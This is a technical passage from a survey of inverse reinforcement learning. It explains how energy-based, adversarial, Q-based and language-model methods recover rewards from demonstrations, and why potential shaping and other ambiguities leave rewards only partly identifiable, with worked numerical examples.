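| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 | 142 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 4,142 | 0 | 5,417 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the simulated half-cheetah ran faster than the expert but imitated it less closely. Kim and colleagues explain that the learner concentrated on the most common part of the expert's behaviour. The same tendency keeps the learner at the door, but here the expert's most common behaviour is running fast, so the true return goes up. A high return on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has matched the expert. The bonus's weight also has to be chosen carefully, since at 0.1 the bonus overwhelms the reward and the robots barely move forward.

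The bound is also loose, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and it would not change the result in the door example. If the expert always leaves after exactly six steps, its position at each step is certain, so its actions have no entropy and its consecutive states have no mutual information. The same holds for a learner that always waits. The bound therefore adds nothing for either, and waiting still has the higher total. The distance-based bonus may behave differently, since it also uses states recorded under earlier policies.

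Errors in the density can also mislead any such method. When Kim and colleagues replaced the energy with another type of density model in tests on Ant, a four-legged robot, the model contained false peaks. The learner converged on these peaks, and its return fell from 4,293 to 555.

A different correction removes the expert's state frequencies from the reward altogether. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, assume that the demonstrations contain states but no actions, like video recordings of traffic. They model the probability of the expert's next state s′ given its current state s. Their reward is

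r = log ρ_E(s′|s) + log π′(a|s,s′) − log p(s′|s,a)

where π′ is the probability that the learner took action a, given that it moved from s to s′, and p is the dynamics of the environment. By Bayes' theorem, these two terms and the entropy bonus together account for the learner's own probability of moving from s to s′. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on this reward then minimises the exact KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's state trajectories, and no term is left over.

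In the door example, the expert stays at the door on five of the six steps it spends there, so the probability of staying is 5/6 and the probability of leaving is 1/6. Once the expert leaves, each move is certain. If each action has only one possible result, and that result identifies the action, the last two terms of the reward are zero. A policy that always waits at the door scores log(5/6) at each of nine transitions, or about −1.6 in total. Assuming the learner stays at the goal once it arrives, a policy that leaves the door with probability 1/6 at each step scores zero, because its entropy bonus cancels the negative reward. This is the best possible policy under this objective, but it reproduces the expert's six-step wait only on average.

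Boborzi and colleagues call their reward interpretable, and each of its parts has a clear meaning as the log-probability of a definite event. But π′ changes with the learner's policy, so the reward is not a fixed function. In a deterministic environment, the part that comes from the expert describes the expert's usual next move but not what the expert hopes to gain by it. Unlike EBIL, their method lets them estimate how closely the learner matches the expert and select the best policy without access to the true reward, because it models every density in the divergence.

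### Learning energies at several noise widths

EBIL's other problem was that its reward gives little guidance far from the demonstrations. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) address this by using many noise levels instead of one. They train simulated humanoids to walk, run and perform martial arts from motion-capture recordings. Because these recordings contain a person's postures but no motor commands, NEAR fits its energy to transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states (s,s′).

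Using a single noise width requires a compromise. With little noise, the energy is accurate near the data but unreliable for a beginner's clumsy movements, which are far from it. Adding a lot of noise makes the energy cover those movements but blurs the differences between good and mediocre imitation. For the cab speeds, noise with σ = 20 would shrink the energy difference between 30 and 34 mph from 2 to 0.02.

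NEAR uses 50 widths, from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14% narrower than the one before. For each width σ, the loss is

½ ‖(y − x)/σ² − ∇E(y,σ)‖²

averaged over the data, the noise and the widths. Apart from a constant factor that depends on σ, this is EBIL's loss. Diwan and colleagues then reverse the sign of the energy, so that high values mean closeness to the expert and the learner can maximise the energy directly. A "high-energy" transition in NEAR is thus a low-energy one in EBIL. The paper's "high noise levels" can also mislead, because the levels are numbered from wide to narrow and a high level has little noise.

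Policy training starts with the widest noise. Just after switching to each width, the algorithm records the average energy of the learner's transitions, then compares later averages with it. If the average has risen by more than a set fraction, the algorithm moves to the next narrower width. If it has fallen by more than that fraction, the algorithm goes back to the wider one. This is meant to keep the reward always informative about the learner's current movements and make it more demanding as they improve.

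To make learning easier with small datasets, Diwan and colleagues use one network e(x) for all of NEAR's widths and define the energy at width σ as e(x)/σ. Taken literally, this definition means that every width ranks transitions in the same order. Moving to the next narrower width multiplies all energies by about 1.17, which makes the reward steeper without changing its shape. The learner therefore does not get a wide, blurred reward first and a sharp one later. The definition is consistent with one reason the researchers give for narrowing, which is that the same progress earns a larger increase in reward at a narrower width.

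The paper's own comparison suggests that narrowing the width during training has a limited effect. For walking and running, it made no significant difference compared with keeping the width at about 9.2. For holding a crane pose, the average error in body-part positions fell from 1.38 to 0.94 with narrowing, but the fixed-width results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

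Diwan and colleagues also report that training becomes unpredictable at narrow widths, where the learner's return often drops after a switch. They suggest that some of the learner's movements then fall outside the region where the new energy is well defined. This is hard to reconcile with an energy computed as a single network's output divided by σ, because a switch changes the energy of every movement by the same factor. The abrupt change of scale may itself disturb training. Diwan and colleagues propose smaller steps between widths, or applying the new energy only to transitions that it covers. They found that training was steadier when they added a fixed reward for the task, such as one for moving forward.

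NEAR adjusts the energy before giving it to the learner as a reward. It subtracts the learner's best recent average reward, divides by 10 and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The same movement can therefore receive a positive reward early in training and a negative one later. Someone could inspect or reuse the frozen network e(x) as a candidate for the recovered reward, but the signal that trained the policy also depends on the learner's history.

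*Score-Matching Motion Prior*, a more recent method by Mu and colleagues (2025), uses several widths at once instead of switching between them. It trains a network to remove noise from recorded movements, then freezes the network. As *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes it, the method scores each of the learner's movements by the network's denoising error, combined over a fixed set of noise levels. The reward function therefore stays the same while the learner trains.

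The reward still depends on how often the expert visits each state, even if we use several widths or fit transitions. The log-density of a transition is log ρ_E(s′|s) + log ρ_E(s), and Boborzi and colleagues' reward includes only the first term. In the door example, five of the expert's nine transitions go from the door to the door. With an exact log-density of transitions as the reward, waiting throughout scores −5.3, which is higher than the expert's path at −11.7. Diwan and colleagues report a related failure in practice, where the policy tends to settle into a local optimum if the recordings contain a movement and its reverse equally often.

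## Energies over actions and the values they encode

An energy fitted to the expert's actions given the state does not capture how often the expert visits each state. If the expert follows a soft-optimal policy, this energy equals the negative soft Q-value plus an unknown offset for each state. Several methods try to remove or estimate this offset, and the reward they recover depends largely on how they do it.

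### The score of an action and the slope of its value

A soft-optimal expert with temperature α satisfies

log π_E(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α

The soft value V(s) is the same for every action, so it disappears when we take the gradient with respect to the action:

∇ₐ log π_E(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s,a) / α

The left side is the score of the expert's action distribution, which a network can learn from demonstrations by denoising. Adding up the slopes gives back Q within each state, but the constant of integration can differ from state to state:

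E(s,a) = −Q(s,a)/α + c(s)

Suppose cab drivers' speeds on each of two streets follow the Gaussian distribution from the earlier example. At α = 1, the soft Q-value of driving at speed a is −(a − 30)²/8 plus a constant for the street. That constant might be −5 on a street near the destination and −40 on one across town. Because the speeds have the same distribution on both streets, the fitted energies have the same slopes. We can tell from them that 30 mph is better than 34 by 2 units on either street, but not that the first street is the better place to be.

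An energy offset that varies by state matters when a learner sums −E over many steps. If the network happens to produce energies that are 3 lower on the street across town, the learner receives 3 more reward for each step there. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* acknowledges that such an offset is not potential shaping in general and can change the best policy.

The identity also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward, which demonstrations from one environment cannot refute. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) contains a short proof. If the reward is r = log π_E and α = 1, the exponentials of the rewards in each state are the action probabilities, which sum to 1. Since log 1 = 0, V = 0 everywhere solves the soft value equations, so Q equals r and the soft-optimal policy is π_E. The same proof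 applies to a driver who tosses a coin at every junction, so a close fit between energy and behaviour is not evidence that the expert was pursuing a goal.

### EnergyFlow: one network that acts and scores

The same 2026 paper uses the score identity to build EnergyFlow, a method for robot arms. The method starts from the diffusion policy, a common type of robot controller that begins with a random action and removes noise through small corrections until the action resembles what the expert would do in the current state. An ordinary diffusion policy outputs each correction directly, as a vector. EnergyFlow's network outputs a single number, the energy, and the correction is computed from the energy's slope, so the same network can both generate actions and score them.

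In training, EnergyFlow adds Gaussian noise to the expert's action but not to the state. If ε is standard Gaussian noise and y = a + σε is the noised action, the loss is

σ² ‖−∇E(y,s,σ) + ε/σ‖²

averaged over the demonstrations and over widths σ from 0.01 to 10, in units where the actions have a standard deviation of 1. Apart from weighting, this is the denoising loss of EBIL with the state held fixed. To act, the robot follows the slope in 20 steps from wide noise to narrow. To compute a reward, the method evaluates the energy at almost the narrowest width.

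A scalar is used because a vector field need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose three actions, numbered anticlockwise, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the correction at each point (x, y) is the vector (−y, x), which points anticlockwise. Integrating this field along the straight line from the first action to the second gives a gain of 0.87, and so do the lines from the second to the third and from the third back to the first. Each action would then be better than the one before it, with the first also better than the third, and no reward function can rank them that way.

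Only some non-gradient fields induce such cycles, although the paper states this of non-gradient fields in general. If all the arrows point right but are longer at the top of the plane than at the bottom, the action further to the right is always preferred, so there is no cycle. But the size of that preference depends on the path along which one adds up the arrows, so there is still no well-defined reward. A scalar energy rules out both the cycles and the path dependence. EBIL and NEAR also learn scalars, so they avoid both problems too.

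Another argument for the scalar is that it may generalise better. The paper bounds the Rademacher complexity of each class of functions, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. For unrestricted vector fields over d action coordinates, the bound grows as √d, while for gradients it depends on L, a limit on how sensitive the network's features are to their inputs. Gradients should therefore need less data if L is much smaller than √d times the size of the features. However, L adds up the sensitivity over all the coordinates, so it can also grow as √d if the features are about equally sensitive to each one. The result also applies only to the accuracy of the gradients, not to comparisons between states.

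Errors in the slope carry over to the ranking of actions in a predictable way. If the learned score is within η of the true score everywhere, the error in the energy difference between two actions a and a′ is at most

η ‖a − a′‖

With η = 0.1 and two actions 2 units apart, the energy difference is off by at most 0.2, which changes the actions' estimated probability ratio by a factor of at most 1.22. This bound requires the score's error to be at most η everywhere. The paper calls this assumption mild because networks with bounded weights are smooth, but a smooth function can still be far from the true one. Denoising only makes the score accurate on average near the expert's actions. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left or the right but never drives into it, comparing left with right requires adding up the energy's estimated slopes across actions that steer into the obstacle, where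 there is no data.

### What centring leaves in the reward

To deal with the unknown offset, EnergyFlow subtracts the average energy of random actions in the same state. The random actions a′ come from a standard Gaussian, and 16 of them provide the estimate:

r̃(s,a) = −E(s,a) + average of E(s,a′)

The offset c(s) appears in both terms and cancels. With α = 1, what remains is Q(s,a) − Q̄(s), where Q̄(s) is the mean soft Q-value of random actions. Writing Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then adding and subtracting V(s), gives

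r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) + [V(s) − Q̄(s)]

The first three terms are the true reward plus potential shaping, with the soft value as Φ, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The term in brackets is a bonus that depends only on the state and does not cancel along a trajectory. It equals the average of −log π_E(a′|s) over random actions, which is a constant plus the KL divergence of the random action distribution from the expert's. The bonus is larger in states where the expert strongly prefers a few actions than in states where almost any action works.

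For a cab at a junction with two turnings, where a random action picks either with equal probability, the bonus works out as follows:

| Soft Q-values of the two turnings | V | Mean Q | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and −20 | −19.31 | −20 | 0.69 |
| −20 and −22 | −19.87 | −21 | 1.13 |
| −20 and −30 | −20.00 | −25 | 5.00 |

This can reverse a choice of route. Suppose the true reward is minus the minutes spent, without discounting. At the first junction, the cab can take a direct road or a detour that is 10 minutes longer. The direct road has no further junctions, while the detour has three, and a wrong turning at any of them adds another 10 minutes. The direct road's total centred reward is 5. The detour's is 10, from −5 at the first junction and 5 for each of the three correct turnings after it, so a learner trained on the centred reward prefers the detour.

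In robot manipulation the bonus may often help. An expert has to be precise when grasping an object or fitting a nut on a peg, and the task can't be completed without these steps. The bonus would counteract EBIL's tendency to undervalue such brief but essential steps. The paper attributes the benefit of centring to a reward based on "state transitions rather than state density", but the formula contains no next state and depends on the future only through Q. If the bonus does help, it is because these tasks require precision at essential steps, which the theory does not guarantee.

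The baseline also has a practical weakness, which is that it mostly averages extrapolated energies. At a noise width of about 0.01, the noised actions in training are very close to the expert's, but the random actions used for the baseline have a standard deviation of 1 and mostly fall far outside that region.

### The discriminator of adversarial IRL

Subtracting V(s) instead of Q̄(s) would leave no bonus. The result would be the soft advantage, which at α = 1 is log π_E(a|s), a correctly shaped version of the true reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) reaches this function by another route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the discriminator that Finn and colleagues had proposed for whole trajectories. They found that training on whole trajectories was too noisy to work well and applied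 the same form to single steps:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the program can compute, and f is the function to be learned. The learner's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). So f acts as the reward, and −log π supplies the entropy bonus.

Training settles when the learner behaves exactly like the expert. The best discriminator then outputs D = ½ everywhere, which requires exp f = π_E and therefore f = log π_E. This f has no unknown offset because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

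At the earlier junction, where the soft Q-values were −20 for the motorway and −22 for the local road, f would be −0.13 and −2.13, while the true rewards were −3 and −1. Someone who read f as the driver's reward would conclude that the driver likes motorways, when the driver only wants to arrive sooner. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" because its value for each action depends on what the best policy does in the training environment. If the motorway closes further along, f is still higher for the turn towards it.

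Their remedy is to give f the structure

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

and to report g as the reward. At the optimum f equals the soft advantage, which for deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Matching the terms gives g = r and h = V, each up to a constant. The proof needs both conditions, and it also needs the states to be linked, in the sense that chains of states with a common predecessor connect them all. Minutes spent on a road segment can count as a reward for the state. If the driver also dislikes U-turns, the reward depends on the action, and the guarantee no longer applies.

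### Turning soft Q-values back into rewards

If we know the soft Q-values and the dynamics, we can solve for the reward directly:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

At the same junction, the next states are worth −17 for the motorway and −21 for the local road, so the formula gives −20 + 17 = −3 for the motorway and −22 + 21 = −1 for the local road. These are the true rewards, now in the right order. The calculation works because the values on both sides of each step are on the same scale, which an energy over actions does not guarantee.

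Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, built a method around this formula, the inverse soft Bellman operator. For a fixed policy it pairs every Q with exactly one reward and every reward with exactly one Q. The method can therefore search over Q alone, and both the policy and the reward follow from it. Writing r_Q for the implied reward, the objective to maximise is

E_expert[φ(r_Q(s,a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

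The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions, and the second lowers the value of the starting state, so that Q cannot rise everywhere. The function φ penalises extreme rewards. One version is φ(r) = r − λr², where λ is a positive weight.

The penalty also selects the reward. Without it, φ(r) = r, so the values along the expert's trajectories cancel and the objective reduces to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the demonstrations. This is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also the objective in behavioural cloning. Adding the same offset to every Q-value in a state does not change it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that the penalty favours some shaped versions of the reward over others but does not identify the true one. Singling out one reward would require additional information, such as an action whose reward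 is known in every state.

The squared penalty may even be lower for the soft advantage than for the true reward. Garg and colleagues define the penalty as an average over the expert's data. If the expert nearly always makes the same choice in each state, the soft advantage, log π_E, is close to zero for almost every recorded action, so it incurs almost no penalty. A true reward of minus the minutes spent implies the same behaviour but is penalised at every step.

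### Loop-Free IRL: estimating the offset

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the score identity with Bellman inversion. Its method trains each network once, in sequence, instead of alternating between reward and policy updates.

The method first trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations to obtain the score. It then trains a second network, Q̂, to have the slope that the score identity requires. An extra term in Q̂'s loss trains it to rate the expert's action above slightly perturbed actions by a margin of 1.

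The next step is to estimate the soft value. Integrating over actions takes too much computation when actions have many coordinates, so Chen and colleagues instead look for the only value v for which the average of exp((Q̂(s,a) − v)/α) over actions from a reference policy is 1. A network finds v by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q̂ − v)/α. For Q-values of −20 and −22 and a reference policy that picks either action with equal probability, v is −20.57 at α = 1. This is lower than the earlier −19.87 by log 2 because the formula now averages over the two actions instead of summing.

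A fourth network estimates an offset b(s) to add to both Q̂ and V̂. Its loss penalises the squared implied reward along recorded transitions, penalises large offsets, and pushes Q̂ + b towards zero in absorbing states. These are states that the agent never leaves, such as completion or failure, and where the reward is zero by definition. After refitting V to the corrected Q-values, the method computes Q − γV(s′) for each transition, clips extreme results, normalises them, and trains a final network to predict them. The transitions come from the demonstrations and from recordings of the reference policy, which show where other actions lead.

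In theory, the choice of offset should hardly matter. If r₀ is the reward without an offset, the reward with offset b is

r_b = r₀ + b(s) − γ b(s′)

This is potential shaping with Φ = −b, so every choice of b leads to the same best policy. After the inversion, the offset enters the reward with opposite signs at consecutive steps and cancels. With −E as the reward, it enters once and accumulates, so the ambiguity is harmful.

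Yet when Chen and colleagues removed b, results got worse in their mazes and in their simulated kitchen, pen-handling and block-pushing tasks. They take this as support for calibrating the values. Since the theorem on shaping is exact, the results must have worsened because the experiments do not meet its conditions, and several of these conditions could be responsible.

One is the end of an episode. Suppose an episode can end in a crash and the uncorrected offset there is −5. The step into the crash then receives a spurious reward of 5γ. In theory, later rewards cancel this bonus, because the learner stays in the crashed state and receives −5(1 − γ) per step forever. If training stops counting rewards when the episode ends, the bonus remains. The loss on absorbing states prevents this, and it is the only part of the offset's training that contains new information about the true values. The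 other two parts, like IQ-Learn's penalty, push toward small numbers.

Approximation can also distort the implied rewards. The slope-matching loss doesn't keep the offset of Q̂ similar in neighbouring states, so these rewards can contain large jumps. Clipping cuts off some of the jumps, and a clipped jump no longer cancels against the next one. Normalising the rewards by their overall standard deviation shrinks the useful part to about a tenth if the jumps are ten times as large as the variation in the true reward. At a fixed temperature, the learner then acts as if the entropy bonus were ten times as important.

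The test itself may also contribute to the drop. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues evaluate rewards for the pen and block-pushing tasks by how well the rewards separate good trajectories from bad ones. Shaping changes a trajectory's score by an amount that depends on its first and last states, so two rewards with the same best policy can score differently on this test. If the ablation uses the same measure for these tasks, a drop does not show that the uncorrected reward would train a worse policy.

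Two further experiments show how much the result depends on choices that the demonstrations do not settle. One such choice is the margin between expert and perturbed actions. With an exact score, the margin would be unnecessary, since the slopes already determine the differences. For the cab speeds, 32 mph is only 0.5 worse than 30, so a margin of 1 would distort the values. In the simplest maze, however, policies trained on the reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. This suggests that the learned slopes alone are not accurate enough.

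The other choice is the reference policy, which describes how the expert would act without any reward. If most drivers in a city drive at 30 mph out of habit, a driver who does the same shows no preference relative to that habit, but a strong one relative to speeds picked at random. Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference policy with a Gaussian one not fitted to the demonstrations. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the uniform version had a return of 285 and the Gaussian version 208. On Hopper, the Gaussian version did better, with 3,868 against 3,414. They note that it is impossible to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward using demonstrations alone.

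### Language models as soft Q-functions

Since 2025, several papers have applied the same identity to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are deterministic because the chosen token is added to the end of the text. The model outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible token, and the token probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A soft-optimal policy has this form, with the logits as soft Q-values. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) describes a language model as an optimal soft Q-function, with the suitable qualification "under some reward".

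Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extract that reward with the inverse soft Bellman operator and call it the endogenous reward. At α = 1 and without discounting, the reward of a token is

r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a complete response the values cancel, apart from the first, and the total is

log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks those responses by the probability the model assigns them. Li and colleagues likewise note that text frequent in the training data receives a higher reward.

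The rewards of individual tokens are less certain than the total. Adding 10 to all the logits that follow the third token changes no probability, but it lowers the third token's reward by 10 and raises the fourth's by 10. Training to predict the next token does not penalise such a change, so the token-level rewards depend partly on arbitrary offsets in the network's logits. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which interprets fine-tuning on demonstrations as maximum-entropy IRL, describes the recovered reward as unique only up to potential shaping. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to eliminate the ambiguity by taking the reward with the smallest norm. This selects one reward, but by convention, as IQ-Learn's penalty does.

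Li and colleagues accept that no method could recover the true reward even from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, but they prove that the endogenous reward nearly reproduces the true preferences between two responses to the same prompt. If the model's log-probability for each token is within δ of the expert's, the preference probabilities under the endogenous and true rewards differ by at most αHδ/2 for responses of H tokens. For 500 tokens, with α = 1 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 2.5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so at this length the bound is informative only when δ is below 0.004 for every token.

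The theorem also assumes that whoever wrote the training text was soft-optimal for the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the method's conditions. The assumption is plausible for a curated set of good answers, but much less so for general web text, whose many authors had different aims.

Li and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning a model on its own endogenous reward improves the bound on its error from quadratic to linear in response length. The optimal policy for this training depends on the entropy bonus. With the bonus at the original temperature, the best policy is the original model itself, since log π is the reward for which π is soft-optimal. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the most probable response. Training without the bonus therefore concentrates probability on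 responses that were already likely, which helps when the most probable response is also the best one.

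## What demonstrations cannot determine about a reward

Even if we knew the exact probability of every action an expert might take in every state, many rewards would still explain the behaviour equally well. The arbitrary offsets in these methods therefore do not come from poor algorithms or too little data. If the candidate rewards all favour the same behaviour, any of them will do for training a policy in the same environment. But a person who interprets one of them, or uses it in a different environment, may be misled.

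### The all-zero reward and potential shaping

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that an all-zero reward is consistent with any expert's behavior. To exclude it, they looked for the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Like IQ-Learn's penalty, this criterion is a convention and adds no evidence about the expert. The earlier reward of −1 for each departure from a cab driver's usual choices even makes the driver's policy uniquely optimal, but it doesn't reveal the driver's reasons.

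Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best, and the proof is short. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

Σₜ γ^t [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

because each step's γΦ(sₜ₊₁) cancels the −Φ(sₜ₊₁) of the next step, and discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero if Φ is bounded. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The dynamics play no part in the argument, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor. It also holds for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, since shaping does not affect the entropy bonus. As with Loop-Free IRL's offset, Φ has to be zero in the final states if episodes can end.

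### Every reward that explains a soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert reveals more than an optimal one, because the action probabilities show by how much one action beats another. The all-zero reward, for instance, now predicts that the expert picks actions uniformly at random, which most experts visibly don't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain. For any function v of the state, the reward

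r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes the expert's policy π soft-optimal, and v is then the soft value.

To check this, suppose that v is the soft value. The soft Q-value is the reward plus γ E[v(s′)], which leaves α log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for the soft value gives

α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

since the probabilities sum to 1. So v is consistent with itself, and for γ below 1 the equations have only one solution. The resulting policy is exp((Q − v)/α), which is π. There are no other candidates, because any reward that explains the expert has some soft value V, and rearranging α log π = Q − V gives the same formula with v = V.

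Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk entries, k for each state. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities sum to 1, so one number per state, v(s), is missing.

Setting v to zero gives α log π, the soft advantage that AIRL's discriminator learns. Every other candidate reward is a shaped version of this one, with potential Φ = −v, so all the candidates rank policies the same way in the expert's environment. The offset in Loop-Free IRL keeps its reward among these candidates, but the offset in EnergyFlow's energy does not. If the dynamics change, the candidates may rank policies differently, because E[v(s′)] is an average over the old dynamics.

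### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which do what their names suggest. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, an expert stays with probability 0.8 in either state. Since log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61, two choices of v give these rewards:

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both states | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
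| v = 0 in A, 1 in B | −0.22 | −2.51 | −0.12 | −0.61 |

In the top row, the future value is zero in both states, so the soft Q-values equal the rewards. Their exponentials, 0.8 and 0.2, are the expert's probabilities.

In the bottom row, an action that leads to B earns a further 0.9 × 1. The soft Q-values in A are −0.22 for staying and −2.51 + 0.9 = −1.61 for switching, so the probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2. In B, the soft Q-values are −0.12 + 0.9 = 0.78 for staying and −0.61 for switching. Their exponentials, 2.17 and 0.54, sum to 2.72, or e, so the soft value of B is 1, as assumed. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

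The two rows imply different descriptions of the expert, and behaviour in this environment cannot show which is true. According to the top row, the expert is indifferent between A and B and dislikes moving. According to the bottom row, B is the better place, and the expert would go there more often if the reward for leaving A were not so low. With v = 10 in B, the reward for switching from B is 8.39, the highest in the table, although the expert takes that action only a fifth of the time.

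### What narrows the set

The ambiguity arises because a choice depends on the immediate reward and the value of the next state together, so anything that separates the two reduces it. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This holds when the two environments differ enough for their equations to determine the value function v up to a constant.

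The two-state environment satisfies this condition for any two discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, an expert with the top row's reward would still stay 80% of the time in both states. An expert with the bottom row's reward would stay 88% of the time in A and 69% in B.

Cao and colleagues also tested the idea numerically, with a random reward and random dynamics over 10 states and 5 actions. They assumed perfect knowledge of the policy and the dynamics. Six runs with different starting values, using only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, all reproduced the behaviour closely but did not recover the true reward. When the researchers added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the runs consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

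Those two discount factors are far apart, which matters when the policies have to be estimated from data. In the two-state example, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 would move the bottom row's probability of staying in A only from 80% to 80.3%. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of recorded choices. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the stability of the solution depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

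Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also narrows the set, but sometimes the data contradict this assumption. No state-only reward explains the expert above, because preferring to stay in A would require A to be the better state, and preferring to stay in B would require the opposite. If the expert instead chose B as its next state with probability 0.8 from either state, a state-only reward would fit, and it would have to be 1.54 higher in B than in A.

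AIRL relies on this assumption and on the condition that all states are linked through common predecessors. Cao and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues' statement of the theorem leaves the role of actions unclear. With only one action, for example, the states may all be linked, but the expert's behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is necessary and sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

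The linking condition can fail in ordinary benchmarks. In a gridworld where every action moves the agent one square, the agent alternates between the black and white squares of a chessboard. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from that of every black square changes no choice, because each bonus cancels the discounted penalty one step later. If the agent can also stay where it is, black and white squares share predecessors and this ambiguity in the reward disappears.

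A known ending also helps determine the reward. Suppose an episode has a fixed length, the expert knows it, and the reward does not change over time. If the final state carries no extra reward, the last choice depends only on immediate rewards. In the two-state example, an expert making its last choice would stay 80% of the time in both states under the top row, but 91% in A and 62% in B under the bottom row. The second-to-last choice also depends on how much better it is to make the last choice in A than in B, which fixes the rewards of the two states relative to each other. Kim, Garg and others proved a result of this kind in 2021 for deterministic dynamics and zero terminal value, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random dynamics and any known terminal value. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put in the starting state and every other state is at most d steps away,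 d + 1 choices are enough to fix the rewards relative to each other.

The entropy bonus is not essential to these results. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the condition for identifying a reward from several experts stays the same if another strongly convex function of the policy replaces the entropy. The condition does not carry over to experts who always take the best action, or who do so except for occasional random moves, because their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

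Most of the methods described so far learn from one expert in one environment, so they cannot draw on several experts. AIRL, which restricts the reward to a function of the state, and Loop-Free IRL, which sets the value of absorbing states to zero, come closest to meeting these conditions.

### How the ambiguity depends on the expert

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what different kinds of data cannot determine about a reward, even in unlimited amounts. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which adds another ambiguity, called S′-redistribution: any change to the reward that keeps the average reward of each action the same. If crossing a bridge takes 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability, rewards of −10 and −40 are interchangeable with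 −25 for both outcomes. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

The catalogue also includes Boltzmann-rational experts, who choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Q is the ordinary Q-value, which assumes optimal actions from the next step on, and a larger β makes choices less random.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
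| The soft Q-values themselves | S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Trajectories leave slightly more open than policies, because they contain nothing about unreachable states.

The last row allows much more than shaping. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays. A reward of 1 for staying in A and 5 for staying in B fits this behavior, provided that the reward for leaving A is below −35 and the reward for leaving B is below 41. The reward for leaving A could therefore be −36 or −36 million, and the reward for leaving B could be 40 or a large negative number.

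A reward can sensibly be called "right" if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. By this standard, a soft-optimal expert's policy determines the right reward, but an optimal expert's policy determines only which behaviour is best.

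### When the model of the expert is wrong

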